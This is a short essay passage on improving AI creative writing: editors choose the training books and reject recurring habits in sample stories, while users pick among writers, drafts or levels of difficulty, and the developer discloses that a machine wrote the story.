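A developer can build a better writer without settling this dispute, because people can make some of the decisions that a reward model makes badly. An editor can choose the books the model learns from, and these few choices have a large effect on its prose. Editors can also read a few hundred of the finished model's stories as a set and reject recurring habits, such as a narrator who explains the theme.

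Users are better placed to decide whose taste the writing should follow, since more data can't show whether experts or general readers are right. The developer could offer several distinct writers, or several substantially different drafts, and let the user pick. The developer could also reasonably let the user choose how demanding a story should be, since the same person may want Lydia Davis one evening and an easy mystery the next. Readers can decide for themselves whether it matters that a machine wrote the story, provided the developer tells them.
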